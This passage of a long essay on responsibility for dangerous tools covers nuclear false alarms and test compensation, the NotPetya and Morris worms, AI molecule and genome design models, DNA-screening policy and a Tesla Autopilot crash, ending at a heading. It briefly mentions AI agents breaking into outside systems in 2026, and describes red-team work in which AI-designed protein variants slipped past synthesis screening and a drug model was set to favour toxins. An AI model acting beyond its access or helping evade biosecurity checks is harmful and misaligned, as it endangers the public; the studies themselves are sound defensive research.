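The objection is weaker for accidents. In November 1979 the people in charge could not observe the Soviet Union directly and relied on a display. A president can freely decide to retaliate and still be wrong about whether an attack is under way. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* argues that errors and technical faults may eventually coincide in a way that convinces leaders, in the few minutes they have, that an attack is real. The decision to retaliate would still be human, but the people making it would not have wanted to start a war.

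Giving officers more time would probably do the most to prevent a launch on a false alarm. An officer with a day to check can dismiss a false alarm much more safely than one with five minutes. In the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom describes an alarm in October 1979 about a missile off the coast of Oregon, which left him wondering how to spend "the remaining four or five minutes". Blair argued that American planners weakened an important safeguard in the late 1970s by adopting the option of launching while an attack was still under way instead of waiting for proof that it had happened. Some critics would take land-based missiles off high alert so that nobody could launch them at once. Defenders reply that missiles that can't be launched quickly might not survive a real attack.

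The case also gives some reason to doubt Carlsmith's expectation that people would correct the harm a tool does before it became existential. People would notice the harm from a nuclear war but couldn't remove the soot from the sky. By the Rutgers figures, more than a billion people would still survive the largest war, and Australia and New Zealand would fare better than most countries. Such a war would be far worse than any catastrophe in recorded history but probably wouldn't end humanity, so the case doesn't refute Carlsmith.

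### Command, science and compensation

In the United States the president alone can order a nuclear strike, without the agreement of Congress or the defense secretary. The officers who launch the missiles have to check whether the order is authentic, but not whether it is wise. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for that work, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president, and the Air Force discharged him.

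Because the president alone can order a launch, the person responsible is easy to name. It is harder to blame that person for an honest mistake, since a president woken at 3 a.m. with a few minutes to act knows little about what is happening and has little control over it. Much of the responsibility for a mistaken launch would therefore belong to the people who kept a system that required such a quick decision, even though they had years of peacetime to reconsider it.

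The scientists who built the atomic bomb argued about their responsibility for it before anyone had used it. In June 1945, seven of them in Chicago, led by the physicist James Franck, urged the government not to use it on Japan without warning. The Franck Report proposed a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island in front of observers from many countries, and predicted that a surprise attack would start an arms race. It argued that scientists had once been able to disclaim responsibility for how others used their discoveries, but could no longer do so because nuclear power was too dangerous.

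J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, took a different view that month. He and three other leading physicists advised the government that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw no acceptable alternative to military use. They added that scientists had no special competence to solve political and military problems, even though their own advice was about a military problem. Two years later Oppenheimer said that the physicists had "known sin", and in 1949 he opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb.

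President Harry Truman, who had allowed the bombings, reportedly had no patience with Oppenheimer's guilt and insisted that he, not Oppenheimer, had made the decision. He had, but that doesn't clear the physicists of responsibility. They knew what they were making and for whom, and some had a choice about whether to continue. Joseph Rotblat, for example, left Los Alamos in late 1944, once he believed that Germany would not get a bomb.

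American law protected both the government and its contractors from lawsuits over nuclear weapons tests. Companies and universities did much of the testing work under contract, and in 1984 Congress decided that people injured by radiation from that work could sue only the federal government. That same year a federal judge found that officials had negligently failed to warn and protect people living downwind of the Nevada test site. An appeals court overturned the ruling in 1987 because American law doesn't let people sue the government over policy judgements, and the court counted safety decisions at the tests as such judgements.

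Congress responded in 1990 with an apology and the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act. Claimants have to show that they lived or worked in a listed place at the right time and later developed a listed disease. They don't have to show that anyone was careless, or that a test caused their cancer, which is usually impossible to prove for an individual. The programme paid out about $2.6 billion before Congress let it lapse in June 2024.

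Congress revived the act in July 2025 as part of Trump's tax and spending law. It raised the payment for people who lived downwind from $50,000 to $100,000 and at last covered people in New Mexico exposed to fallout from Trinity, the first nuclear test, in 1945. It also added more uranium workers, as well as people who became ill after living near waste from the wartime bomb programme in parts of Missouri, Tennessee, Kentucky and Alaska. Claimants have until the end of 2027 to apply. The scheme gets money to the injured far more reliably than the courts did, but taxpayers, not the officials and contractors who ran the tests, provide all of it.

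The people of the Marshall Islands, where the United States carried out 67 nuclear tests, including Castle Bravo, have fared worse. Under a settlement that took effect in 1986, the United States provided $150 million and the islanders gave up their lawsuits. A tribunal created under the settlement later awarded them more than $2 billion, most of which they never received because the settlement fund ran out.

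## NotPetya and the spread of malware beyond its target

In June 2017, Russia's armed forces apparently lost control of NotPetya, a weapon made of malware (software written to do damage). It had no aims of its own and few abilities beyond copying itself. It began in Ukraine and spread to at least 64 countries, including Russia.

### How it spread

Companies in Ukraine use an accounting program called M.E.Doc to send tax data to the government. In the spring of 2017, hackers broke into its maker's systems and hid a backdoor in the program's updates, which customers' computers downloaded automatically. On 27 June, the eve of Ukraine's Constitution Day, the hackers used the backdoor to deliver NotPetya for a little over three hours, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Yuriy Sergeyevich Andrienko* (2020).

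After that, the malware ran without anyone directing it. It copied itself from infected computers to others, partly through a flaw in Microsoft Windows and partly with passwords it found on them. It then encrypted each computer's files, making them unreadable without a key, and displayed a demand for $300 in bitcoin. It imitated Petya, earlier ransomware whose victims could get their files back by paying. Paying could not recover files encrypted by NotPetya, because its creators had no way to decrypt them.

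NotPetya reached Merck, an American drug company, through a server in Ukraine. It infected about 10,000 machines on the company's worldwide network within 90 seconds and about 20,000 within five minutes, as a New Jersey appeals court recounts in *Merck & Co. v. Ace Am. Ins. Co* (2023). The total eventually passed 40,000, so cutting every connection after five minutes would have saved only about half of them.

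The malware also reached organisations through their business partners. Heritage Valley, a health system in Pennsylvania, was infected through a connection to another company's network about two hours after the hackers began delivering the malware in Ukraine. Its two hospitals could not use critical systems, including those for surgery and radiology, for about a week.

Tom Bossert, formerly President Trump's homeland security adviser, confirmed to *Wired* in 2018 that the White House had put the total damage from NotPetya at more than $10 billion. He compared the attack to using a nuclear bomb to win a small tactical victory. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) also gives $10 billion, but the figure is rough. One count of the losses companies reported, cited by the Council on Foreign Relations, came to only $1.2 billion, though it left out the many businesses that don't publish accounts.

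Maersk, the Danish shipping company, managed 76 ports and nearly a fifth of the world's shipping capacity (Columbia SIPA, 2022). It put its loss at $200 million to $300 million. Merck claimed about $1.4 billion from its insurers (Carrier Management, 2023) and had to borrow vaccine from an American emergency stockpile. Other firms suffered because their suppliers had stopped working. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020) found in *Pirates without Borders* that these effects on customers amplified the initial drop in profits fourfold, and that customers with fewer alternative suppliers lost more.

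### The Morris worm

A much older program had escaped its author's control. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, wrote a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer) to show how weak network security was. He wanted it to spread widely without anyone noticing. Several copies on one computer would slow it down and eventually crash it, so the worm checked whether a computer already had a copy before adding another. But an administrator could then keep the worm out by making a clean computer report that it had a copy, so Morris programmed the worm to copy itself one time in seven even when it got that report.

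One in seven sounds cautious, but a little arithmetic shows why it wasn't. Suppose nearly every computer on a network already has the worm, and each copy tries r computers an hour. A seventh of those attempts produce a new copy, so

copies after an hour = copies now × (1 + r/7)

The number of copies grows about 25-fold in a day if each copy makes one attempt an hour, and doubles every hour if each makes seven. Morris had expected people to clear away surplus copies when they shut their computers down, but they typically did so only once every week or two, which was far too slow to keep up with that growth.

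Robert Morris released the worm on 2 November 1988 from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to hide where it came from, and soon saw it spreading much faster than he had planned. He and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for killing it, but the network was so clogged that they arrived too late.

A jury convicted Morris under a 1986 law against anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorization and thereby causes a loss of at least $1,000. He appealed, arguing that the prosecution also had to prove he intended the damage. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit disagreed. The law's 1984 version had applied "knowingly" to both the access and the damage, but in 1986 Congress applied "intentionally" only to the access. Congress wanted to protect people who opened someone else's files by accident, and Morris's access was deliberate.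 He received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

In 2003, the legal scholar Kerr cited a second federal appeals court, which had also ruled that a later version of the law did not require intent to damage. The current text, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA)*, makes intentionally damaging a computer a separate offence.

The ruling seems fair, since someone who deliberately enters other people's computers should bear the risk of what happens there. The same reasoning would not apply to CrowdStrike, a security company whose faulty update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, because its customers had given it access.

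### Losing control of a tool

It isn't clear how much of NotPetya's spread its creators wanted. The New York Fed's *Cyberattacks and Supply Chain Disruptions* (2021) describes it as spreading "inadvertently" beyond its target, while American prosecutors allege that its creators designed it to reach other victims' networks. Both may be partly right. According to the indictment, the hackers' first altered update sent back the registration numbers of the companies that had installed it, and the hackers looked some of them up, so they could have known that some of the companies were foreign. But they are unlikely to have wanted to infect Rosneft, Russia's largest oil producer. Fortune (2018) reports that Russia cited its own infected computers when it denied responsibility, but those infections are equally good evidence that NotPetya's creators couldn't control where it spread.

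Once NotPetya was released, nobody could shut it down remotely. A month earlier, a British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, had halted another worm, WannaCry, by registering a web address that its code checked before running. NotPetya had no such switch. Researchers found a way to protect computers from it, but someone had to set up the protection on each machine before the worm reached it. The journalist Andy Greenberg reports in *Sandworm* (2019) that Maersk lost all but one of its roughly 150 domain controllers, the servers that keep track of a network's users and their permissions. The remaining one was in Ghana, where a power cut had happened to disconnect it.

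Maschmeyer (2021) argues in *The Subversive Trilemma* that hackers who increase the speed, intensity or control of a cyber operation tend to lose some of the other two. NotPetya fits this well, but malware can escape its target without causing widespread destruction. Stuxnet also escaped and infected about 100,000 computers, but it did little harm to most of them because its makers had written it to sabotage only a particular arrangement of industrial equipment and had given it an expiry date. NotPetya had no comparable limit. The Irregular Warfare Initiative points out that the unintended effects of cyber operations have mostly stayed small, so NotPetya may not be typical.

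Carlsmith contrasted AI that seeks power with nuclear contamination, which isn't trying to spread. NotPetya falls somewhere between them. It spread persistently, trying another way into a computer when one failed. But its developers had fixed the list of methods in advance, and unlike the AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026, it couldn't look for new ones. It did most of its damage before people could react, which is weak evidence against the expectation that people can stop a tool once they notice the harm. Still, the damage had limits, and victims could rebuild.

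### Who answered for it

| Who | Part in the harm | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Russian officers | Allegedly wrote and released NotPetya | Criminal charges, but no trial |
| US National Security Agency (NSA) | Lost the exploit that NotPetya reused | No public penalty |
| M.E.Doc's maker | Failed to keep hackers out of its updates | A police raid and a threat of charges |
| Microsoft | Sold Windows with the flaw, then issued a fix | No penalty |
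| Firms with weak security | Left their networks easy to infect | Their own losses, and in one case a payment to a regulator |

In October 2020 the United States charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, with a series of cyberattacks. Four of them allegedly wrote parts of NotPetya, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020). Prosecutors say some of them celebrated the attack. No court has tested the charges, and none is likely to while the men stay in Russia. If the charges are true, these officers deserve most of the blame, and the GRU shares it because it deployed the malware. Even if they meant to hurt only Ukrainians, they would still be to blame, because attacking Ukrainian banks and newspapers was wrong too.

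The NSA had developed the exploit, code that takes advantage of a flaw. According to EuRepoC (2023), a European database of cyberattacks, a group called the Shadow Brokers claimed in August 2016 to have stolen it along with other tools, and published several of them in April 2017. Michael Rogers, then head of the NSA, rejected the blame in a 2019 interview with The New York Times, asking whether Toyota would be responsible if someone fixed a bomb to one of its pickup trucks and drove it into a crowd. Tom Burt of Microsoft replied that the exploit was already a bomb.

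Burt has the stronger argument here. People buy trucks to carry things, but an exploit has no use except getting into computers without permission. That gave the NSA a stronger duty than Toyota's to keep its product safe. VICE's *NotPetya Ushered In a New Era of Malware* objects that the focus on the stolen code drew attention away from the attackers. That may be true, but the NSA can be at fault for losing the exploit without the GRU being any less at fault for using it.

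Microsoft had issued a fix in March 2017, three months before the attack. Nobody knows how to write an operating system without flaws, which weakens the criticism that Microsoft should never have sold software with this flaw. Many customers hadn't installed the fix, and their neglect could endanger even partners who had, because NotPetya could also use stolen passwords, as Smarter MSP points out.

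Ukrainian police seized the servers of M.E.Doc's maker a week after the attack, and their cybercrime chief told the Associated Press that the firm had ignored repeated warnings and that its staff would face charges. No conviction seems to have followed. In 2017, attackers could reach much of a country's economy through a small accounting-software company whose updates no regulator checked. The European Union has since given software makers legal duties on security.

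Some victims could also have done more to protect themselves. Greenberg reports that Maersk had approved and budgeted for a security overhaul but never carried it out, partly because it didn't count towards senior managers' bonuses. The people accused of writing the malware have paid nothing, but Heritage Valley, a hospital system it crippled, agreed in 2024 to pay American health regulators $950,000 to settle allegations that included failing to assess its security risks properly.

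### Merck and the war exclusion

Merck had 26 property policies against "all risks", with limits totalling $1.75 billion above the first $150 million of losses. They expressly covered corrupted data and software but excluded damage from "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its armed forces or their agents. Most of the insurers refused to pay on that ground. Many later settled, according to Claims Journal's *N.J. Appeals Court Rules War Exclusion Doesn’t Apply to NotPetya Attack* (2023). Eight were still disputing a total of $699 million when the appeals court ruled.

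The insurers argued that "hostile" covers any government action that shows ill will. Their case had some support, because the clause applied in peacetime, the GRU is part of Russia's armed forces, and Britain's defence secretary had spoken of "a new era of warfare" when he blamed Russia for the attack.

The insurers lost because American courts read exclusions narrowly and resolve doubts in the customer's favour. The appeals court held in May 2023 that the exclusion required military action, and that an attack on an accounting-software firm and its civilian customers didn't qualify, even if a government was behind it. Of the earlier rulings on similar clauses that it considered, one had applied the exclusion to claims by soldiers exposed to the herbicide Agent Orange in Vietnam, and another had refused to apply it to an airliner that hijackers blew up after letting everyone off. The trial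 judge had also said that insurers knew about cyberattacks by states and could have changed their wording, but hadn't.

Merck settled with the remaining insurers on confidential terms in January 2024, shortly before New Jersey's Supreme Court was due to hear the case. Brookings' *A Federal Backstop for Insuring Against Cyberattacks* describes a similar refusal by Zurich to pay the food company Mondelez. Mondelez sued and settled in 2022, so no state or federal supreme court in the United States has decided whether a cyberattack can count as war under a war exclusion.

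Insurers had begun to discuss new wording by 2018, when the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter urged them to do so in *Revisiting War Exclusion in Cyber Policies* (2018). From 31 March 2023, before the Merck appeal was over, the insurance market Lloyd's of London required its insurers' stand-alone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function or defend itself. Some of the market's model clauses exempt computers outside the affected country from this exclusion. Under one of those clauses, a firm like Merck might still recover its losses in New Jersey from an attack that had paralysed Ukraine.

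Insurers worry about such attacks because the losses arrive together. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1 per cent chance of losing $10 million in a given year. Its expected bill is

1,000 × 0.01 × $10 million = $100 million

If the firms' risks are independent, about ten of them will claim in a typical year and rarely more than twenty, so the insurer can set aside enough to pay. If one piece of malware would hit all 1,000 at once, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in the bad one. The average yearly payout is the same, but the bad year could bankrupt the insurer. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research group, argues that private insurers can't spread this kind of risk among themselves and wants the federal government to reinsure them (FDD, 2026). Taxpayers would then bear part of the cost of the next attack like NotPetya, along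 with the firms it hit.

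## AI models that design molecules, proteins and genomes

AI models now propose new drugs, new proteins and complete genomes for simple viruses, and some biosecurity researchers fear that someone will use one to design a weapon. A virus that infects people copies itself without anyone directing it, as NotPetya did. NotPetya's victims could wipe their computers and start again, but doctors have no equivalent remedy for an infected patient. The models are tools in the strict sense. They produce a diagram of a molecule or a string of letters, and neither can hurt anyone until a person makes the thing it describes.

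### What the models do

A drug-discovery model typically proposes molecules and scores them on properties such as how well they will bind to their target in the body and how poisonous they will be. It estimates these scores by extrapolating from molecules that chemists have already tested. The model keeps the molecules with the best scores, varies them and scores the new versions. Chemists then make and test a few. *Artificial intelligence in healthcare and medicine*, a review of medical uses, cites a team that used AI to screen millions of structures and found a candidate antibiotic within weeks.

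Other models work on sequences such as DNA, which stores instructions in four chemical letters. Many of those instructions tell a cell which proteins to build. A genome language model learns from DNA much as a chatbot learns from text, and then writes new stretches of DNA. The field is young. CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society that indexes research, counted 88 documents on genetic design, but only ten were about models that write new sequences instead of scoring existing ones.

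These models are highly intelligent by the performance standard, but only within one field, as a chess engine is within chess. They can't order chemicals, hire a laboratory or notice that somebody wants to stop them, but they might help an expert make something worse than anything in nature. Chatbots raise a separate worry because they can explain laboratory work to beginners, which might help more people make what experts can already make.

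### Poisons, redesigned toxins and new viruses

In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, described an exercise they had prepared for a Swiss conference on chemical and biological threats. Their drug-discovery model normally penalises molecules that are likely to be toxic. For the exercise, they set it to favour toxicity instead. In under six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold. These included VX, one of the deadliest known nerve agents, even though it was not in the training data. They also included new molecules that the model rated as more toxic than VX.

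The model's operators had changed what they asked it for, but its capabilities were the same as before. Nobody made any of the molecules, so nobody knows how many are as poisonous as predicted, or how many a chemist could make. Such predictions are also less reliable for molecules unlike those in the model's training data. Chemists have known how deadly VX is since the 1950s, and a person who can't make it gains little from a list of 40,000 alternatives. A new poison might help someone who can already make the old ones, because it would be missing from the lists of chemicals that governments watch.

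Biologists who want to turn a digital sequence into real DNA usually order it from a specialist company. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* calls this step a key choke point because it is where a digital design becomes physical. Many suppliers use software to compare each order with the sequences of known toxins and dangerous pathogens. This method can miss a dangerous protein because two proteins with different sequences can sometimes do the same job.

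In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used AI to produce more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins to test four commercial screening systems, as heise online reports in *Study*. Thousands of the variants went undetected. The Microsoft-led team then worked with the industry to update the software. In a second trial, the updated tools caught 97 per cent of the most dangerous sequences, according to the trade site GlobalSpec.

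The variants existed only on a computer, and some of the proteins might not have worked. So the 3 per cent is a share of predicted threats, and the share of real ones could be higher or lower. The fix also covers only redesigned versions of proteins already known to be dangerous. Software that looks for resemblance has nothing to compare an entirely new protein with, and one expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, thought the harder task would be to predict which of these might do harm.

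A team at the Arc Institute, a research centre in California, went further than either of these groups and made what its models had designed. It announced the results in 2025, and King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, published them in *Science* the following August. Bacteriophages, or phages, are viruses that infect bacteria. The team used as its template ΦX174, a phage with a tiny genome of 5,386 letters that biologists have studied for decades. A single mutation can ruin a genome, so it was far from certain that any of the designs would work. Of the 285 designs tested, 16 produced working phages, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Writes First Functional Virus Genomes from Scratch* (2026):

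16 ÷ 285 ≈ 5.6 per cent

One of the 16 new phages uses a protein from a distantly related virus to pack its DNA, and King and colleagues confirmed this with an electron microscope. A mixture of the phages killed *E. coli* strains that had become resistant to ΦX174, so the method might one day help to treat infections.

This is the best evidence that AI can design a working virus, but it is weaker evidence about weapons. Science News' *AI generated its first working genome* points out that phages don't infect people, and the team chose one of the smallest and best-understood genomes. Viruses that infect people have to get past an immune system and spread between hosts, and nobody has published evidence that a model can design one that does both. A success rate of one in 18 is useful to specialists who can test hundreds of designs, but it would be much less useful to someone working alone,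 who would have to test them without being caught or infected.

### The difficulty of making anything

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists. Its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed at least 13 people, far fewer than a competent attack might have, and its attempts to spread anthrax apparently hurt nobody. The Soviet Union made biological weapons, but employed tens of thousands of people to do so. Anyone trying to make such weapons needs materials, equipment, secrecy and skill gained through trial and error in the laboratory. AI Impacts' argument from catastrophic tools depends on how much of this an AI can supply.

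The best test so far is a randomised trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, attempting tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the trial was harmless. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use chatbots as well as the internet and 76 to use only the internet. The companies' filters for dangerous biology questions were off. Participants were taught only safety and how to use a chatbot, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used one.

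The three central tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with chatbots (5.2 per cent) completed all three, compared with five people without (6.6 per cent). Chatbots seemed to help with growing cells. With them, 68.8 per cent of people succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent without, though chance could explain a gap of that size. People with chatbots also tended to get further through the tasks they didn't finish. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

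The team had expected 18.8 per cent of people to succeed without chatbots and 40.4 per cent with them, but so few finished that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The team therefore pooled the results of all the tasks after the fact, and estimated that chatbots make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. At that rate, a novice who would succeed 20 times in 100 without help would succeed about 28 times with a chatbot, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 52.

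Even a modest benefit could add up over a long project. Suppose a project has five independent steps, and a novice has a 20 per cent chance of completing each one. With a 1.4-fold benefit at every step, the chance of finishing rises from

0.20⁵ ≈ 0.03 per cent

to

0.28⁵ ≈ 0.17 per cent

This is more than five times as high, but still less than one in 500. There was no sign of such compounding in the trial, where the estimated benefit for the three central tasks together was only 1.3-fold. But the trial left out much of the work, since participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain the materials in secret or join the separate tasks into one project.

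Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial team's own commentary, concludes with some confidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 didn't have a large effect. That seems fair, but those models are now several generations old. An analysis by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the think tank RAND, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, found that the chatbots frequently gave participants wrong advice. If so, the novices failed partly because of bad advice, which newer models may give less often, and not only because laboratory skill is hard to put into words.

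Results on written tests look more alarming. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, notes that OpenAI's model o3 beat 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered about 5 per cent of computer-based biology problems correctly without a chatbot and more than 17 per cent with one. Accuracy rose a little less than fourfold, because the fourfold gain the study reports is a ratio of odds. On one set of long virology questions, chatbots didn't help.

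Other assessments from 2026 differ mainly in how far they look ahead. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an American panel, holds that AI can already design novel biological threats. The phage work makes that plausible, but the trial illustrates why a design is not yet a threat. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* found that plenty of hurdles remain, and quoted an expert who expects the risk to be much higher in a year without intervention (summarised by Homeland Security News Wire). The *Bulletin*'s assessment fits the evidence better, though it is partly a forecast.

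Scientists have been able to download powerful biological models for years without any known attack. This would be stronger evidence against the view that capability is dangerous in anyone's hands if the models could do harm alone. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" example, knowing the trick is nearly enough to build the bomb. A biological attack takes much more than a design model, at least for now, so the number of people who have one is a poor guide to how many could carry out an attack.

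### Who could prevent misuse

Several groups could stop an attack before it happens, but few are legally required to try. The table gives their legal position in the United States as of November 2026.

| Who | What they can do | What the law or their funding requires |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of design models | Leave dangerous data out of training, limit who gets access | Apparently nothing specific to these models |
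| DNA suppliers | Check orders and customers | Nothing for private customers; certification, from 2027, to supply scientists with federal life-science funding |
| Laboratories | Secure dangerous material, check staff, review experiments | Registration for listed pathogens and toxins; extra rules for federally funded work |
| Funders | Attach safety conditions to grants | Federal agencies must apply the government's conditions; private funders need not |
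| Governments | Ban weapons, regulate all of the above | Treaties against biological and chemical weapons |

The Arc Institute excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants from its models' training data. This makes the models worse at designing such viruses and has little effect on phage research. But the institute published the models openly, so it can't stop a skilled user from training them further on the excluded data. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can vet users and cut them off, though it has to turn away some honest scientists. Wittmann and colleagues restricted only the sensitive parts of their results, and let an outside biosecurity organisation decide who may see them.

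Recent AI laws mostly miss specialised models. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 both require makers of the most powerful general models to deal with catastrophic risks, but they identify those models mainly by the computing power used in training. A biological model can have major consequences even if it was trained with far less.

DNA suppliers have worried about their part in this for longer. Scientists built poliovirus from its chemical components in 2002, and within a few years some companies were voluntarily screening orders. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes what followed as a series of reactions by companies and government. When screening software flags a sequence, the supplier looks into the customer, their institution and the purpose of the order before deciding whether to fill it.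 In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, who works for a supplier, asks Congress to make these checks compulsory. Screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it may win customers from those that screen.

In April 2024 the US government required recipients of its life-science research grants to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that screen orders, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains. President Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025. It came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which campaigns against nuclear and biological dangers.

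Under the new policy, scientists with federal life-science grants may buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. A certified supplier must screen every order of 50 or more letters with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also check its customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that print DNA inside a laboratory, which must not run a job unless a verified screener has approved it. Scientists who break the rules can lose their funding at once and be barred from federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The rules do not take full effect until October 2027.

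*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, collects experts' reactions to new US rules on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening, but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought the policy would make misuse harder, but criticised its vague wording and the minimum length for screening. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that, for machines laboratories already own, the policy only encourages manufacturers to buy them back or offer a trade-in.

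The policy's largest gap is that it covers only people who take federal money, so a private laboratory can still buy from a supplier that checks nothing. Bills in both houses of Congress would change that. The Senate bill, described in Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, would have the Secretary of Commerce require every gene synthesis provider to screen its orders and customers. In June 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed an open letter in favour of compulsory screening (The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*). They were asking for rules on another industry, which is convenient for AI companies. But that doesn't make the proposal worse, and suppliers such as Gammack's want the same rules.

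How much would wider screening achieve? Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, writing for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, want more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen by 2030, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure applies to the suppliers that screen, then a supplier picked at random would catch a dangerous order with a probability of about

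0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72

An attacker who knew which suppliers were careless would choose one of them rather than pick at random. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies and disclosures that keep outsiders from learning which suppliers are careless.

No American law can close the gap alone. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* estimates that China has about 34 per cent of the world's DNA suppliers, and recommends putting screening on the agenda for talks between the two governments. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more hopeful about commercial pressure, since foreign suppliers might adopt American standards to keep American customers. That could work for large exporters, but it gives firms without American customers no reason to change.

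Laboratories and governments have the oldest duties. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its members to develop or stockpile biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. American law makes it a crime to develop a biological weapon, and laboratories that hold listed pathogens or toxins must register with the government, regardless of who funds them. In 2026 the Trump administration added a policy that requires researchers, their institutions and funding agencies to assess the riskiest experiments before those experiments receive any federal money.

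If someone released a pathogen made this way, they would deserve most of the blame. The model's maker would have a better defence than the NSA had over its stolen exploit, because design models have many important peaceful uses. That defence would be weaker if the maker had known of a specific danger and released the model without any precaution. A supplier that filled the order without checking it would have less excuse, since a check is cheap and the danger has been public since 2002. Suing the supplier would not compensate the victims for much of their loss, because an epidemic could cost far more than the company owns.

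## Tesla's Autopilot and a jury's division of blame

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found the driver George McGee 67 per cent responsible for a fatal car crash and Tesla 33 per cent. Tesla's Autopilot software had been steering McGee's car while he reached for his phone. No court has yet had to divide the blame in this way for a pathogen that an AI model helped to design.

### What Autopilot did

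In 2019 Autopilot had two main functions. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control held a set speed and slowed the car when it got too close to the one in front. Autosteer kept the car in its lane. The car could also sound a collision warning and brake in an emergency, though Tesla and the plaintiffs disagreed about whether those functions belonged to Autopilot. Autopilot didn't stop for stop signs or traffic lights.

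Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (a car that can drive itself anywhere). Autopilot was Level 2, meaning the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and remains responsible for what happens. Tesla checked that drivers were paying attention by sensing their hands on the wheel. A driver who ignored too many warnings got a "strikeout" and lost the use of Autopilot, but could get it back by shifting into park and back into drive.

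According to the owner's manual, Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads. The software also worked on ordinary two-lane roads, where it limited the car to 45 mph. A driver could go faster by pressing the accelerator, and Autosteer would keep steering. After six seconds of this, the display showed a warning that the cruise control would not brake.

### The crash in Key Largo

McGee bought his Model S in early 2019, partly to help with a 100-mile drive between Boca Raton and Key Largo. On the evening of 25 April he was a few miles from home on Card Sound Road, an unlit two-lane road that ends at a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. He was talking on his phone and had pressed the accelerator, taking the car to 62 mph, when he dropped the phone and bent down to get it.

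According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the car's records show that it detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but sounded no alarm and didn't brake. Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before the impact and displayed a visual alert, which the driver was unlikely to see because he was looking at the floor. The car ran through the junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

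At 62 mph a car covers about 91 feet a second. McGee accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, so if he had been watching the road he would have had

1,000 feet ÷ 91 feet per second ≈ 11 seconds

A driver who takes a second and a half to react and then brakes hard needs roughly 320 feet to stop from that speed. According to Tesla's manual, the collision warning had a range of up to 525 feet, so an alarm at that distance could have prevented the crash. Autopilot shut down about 150 feet before the impact, too late for the driver to stop.

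### The case against Tesla

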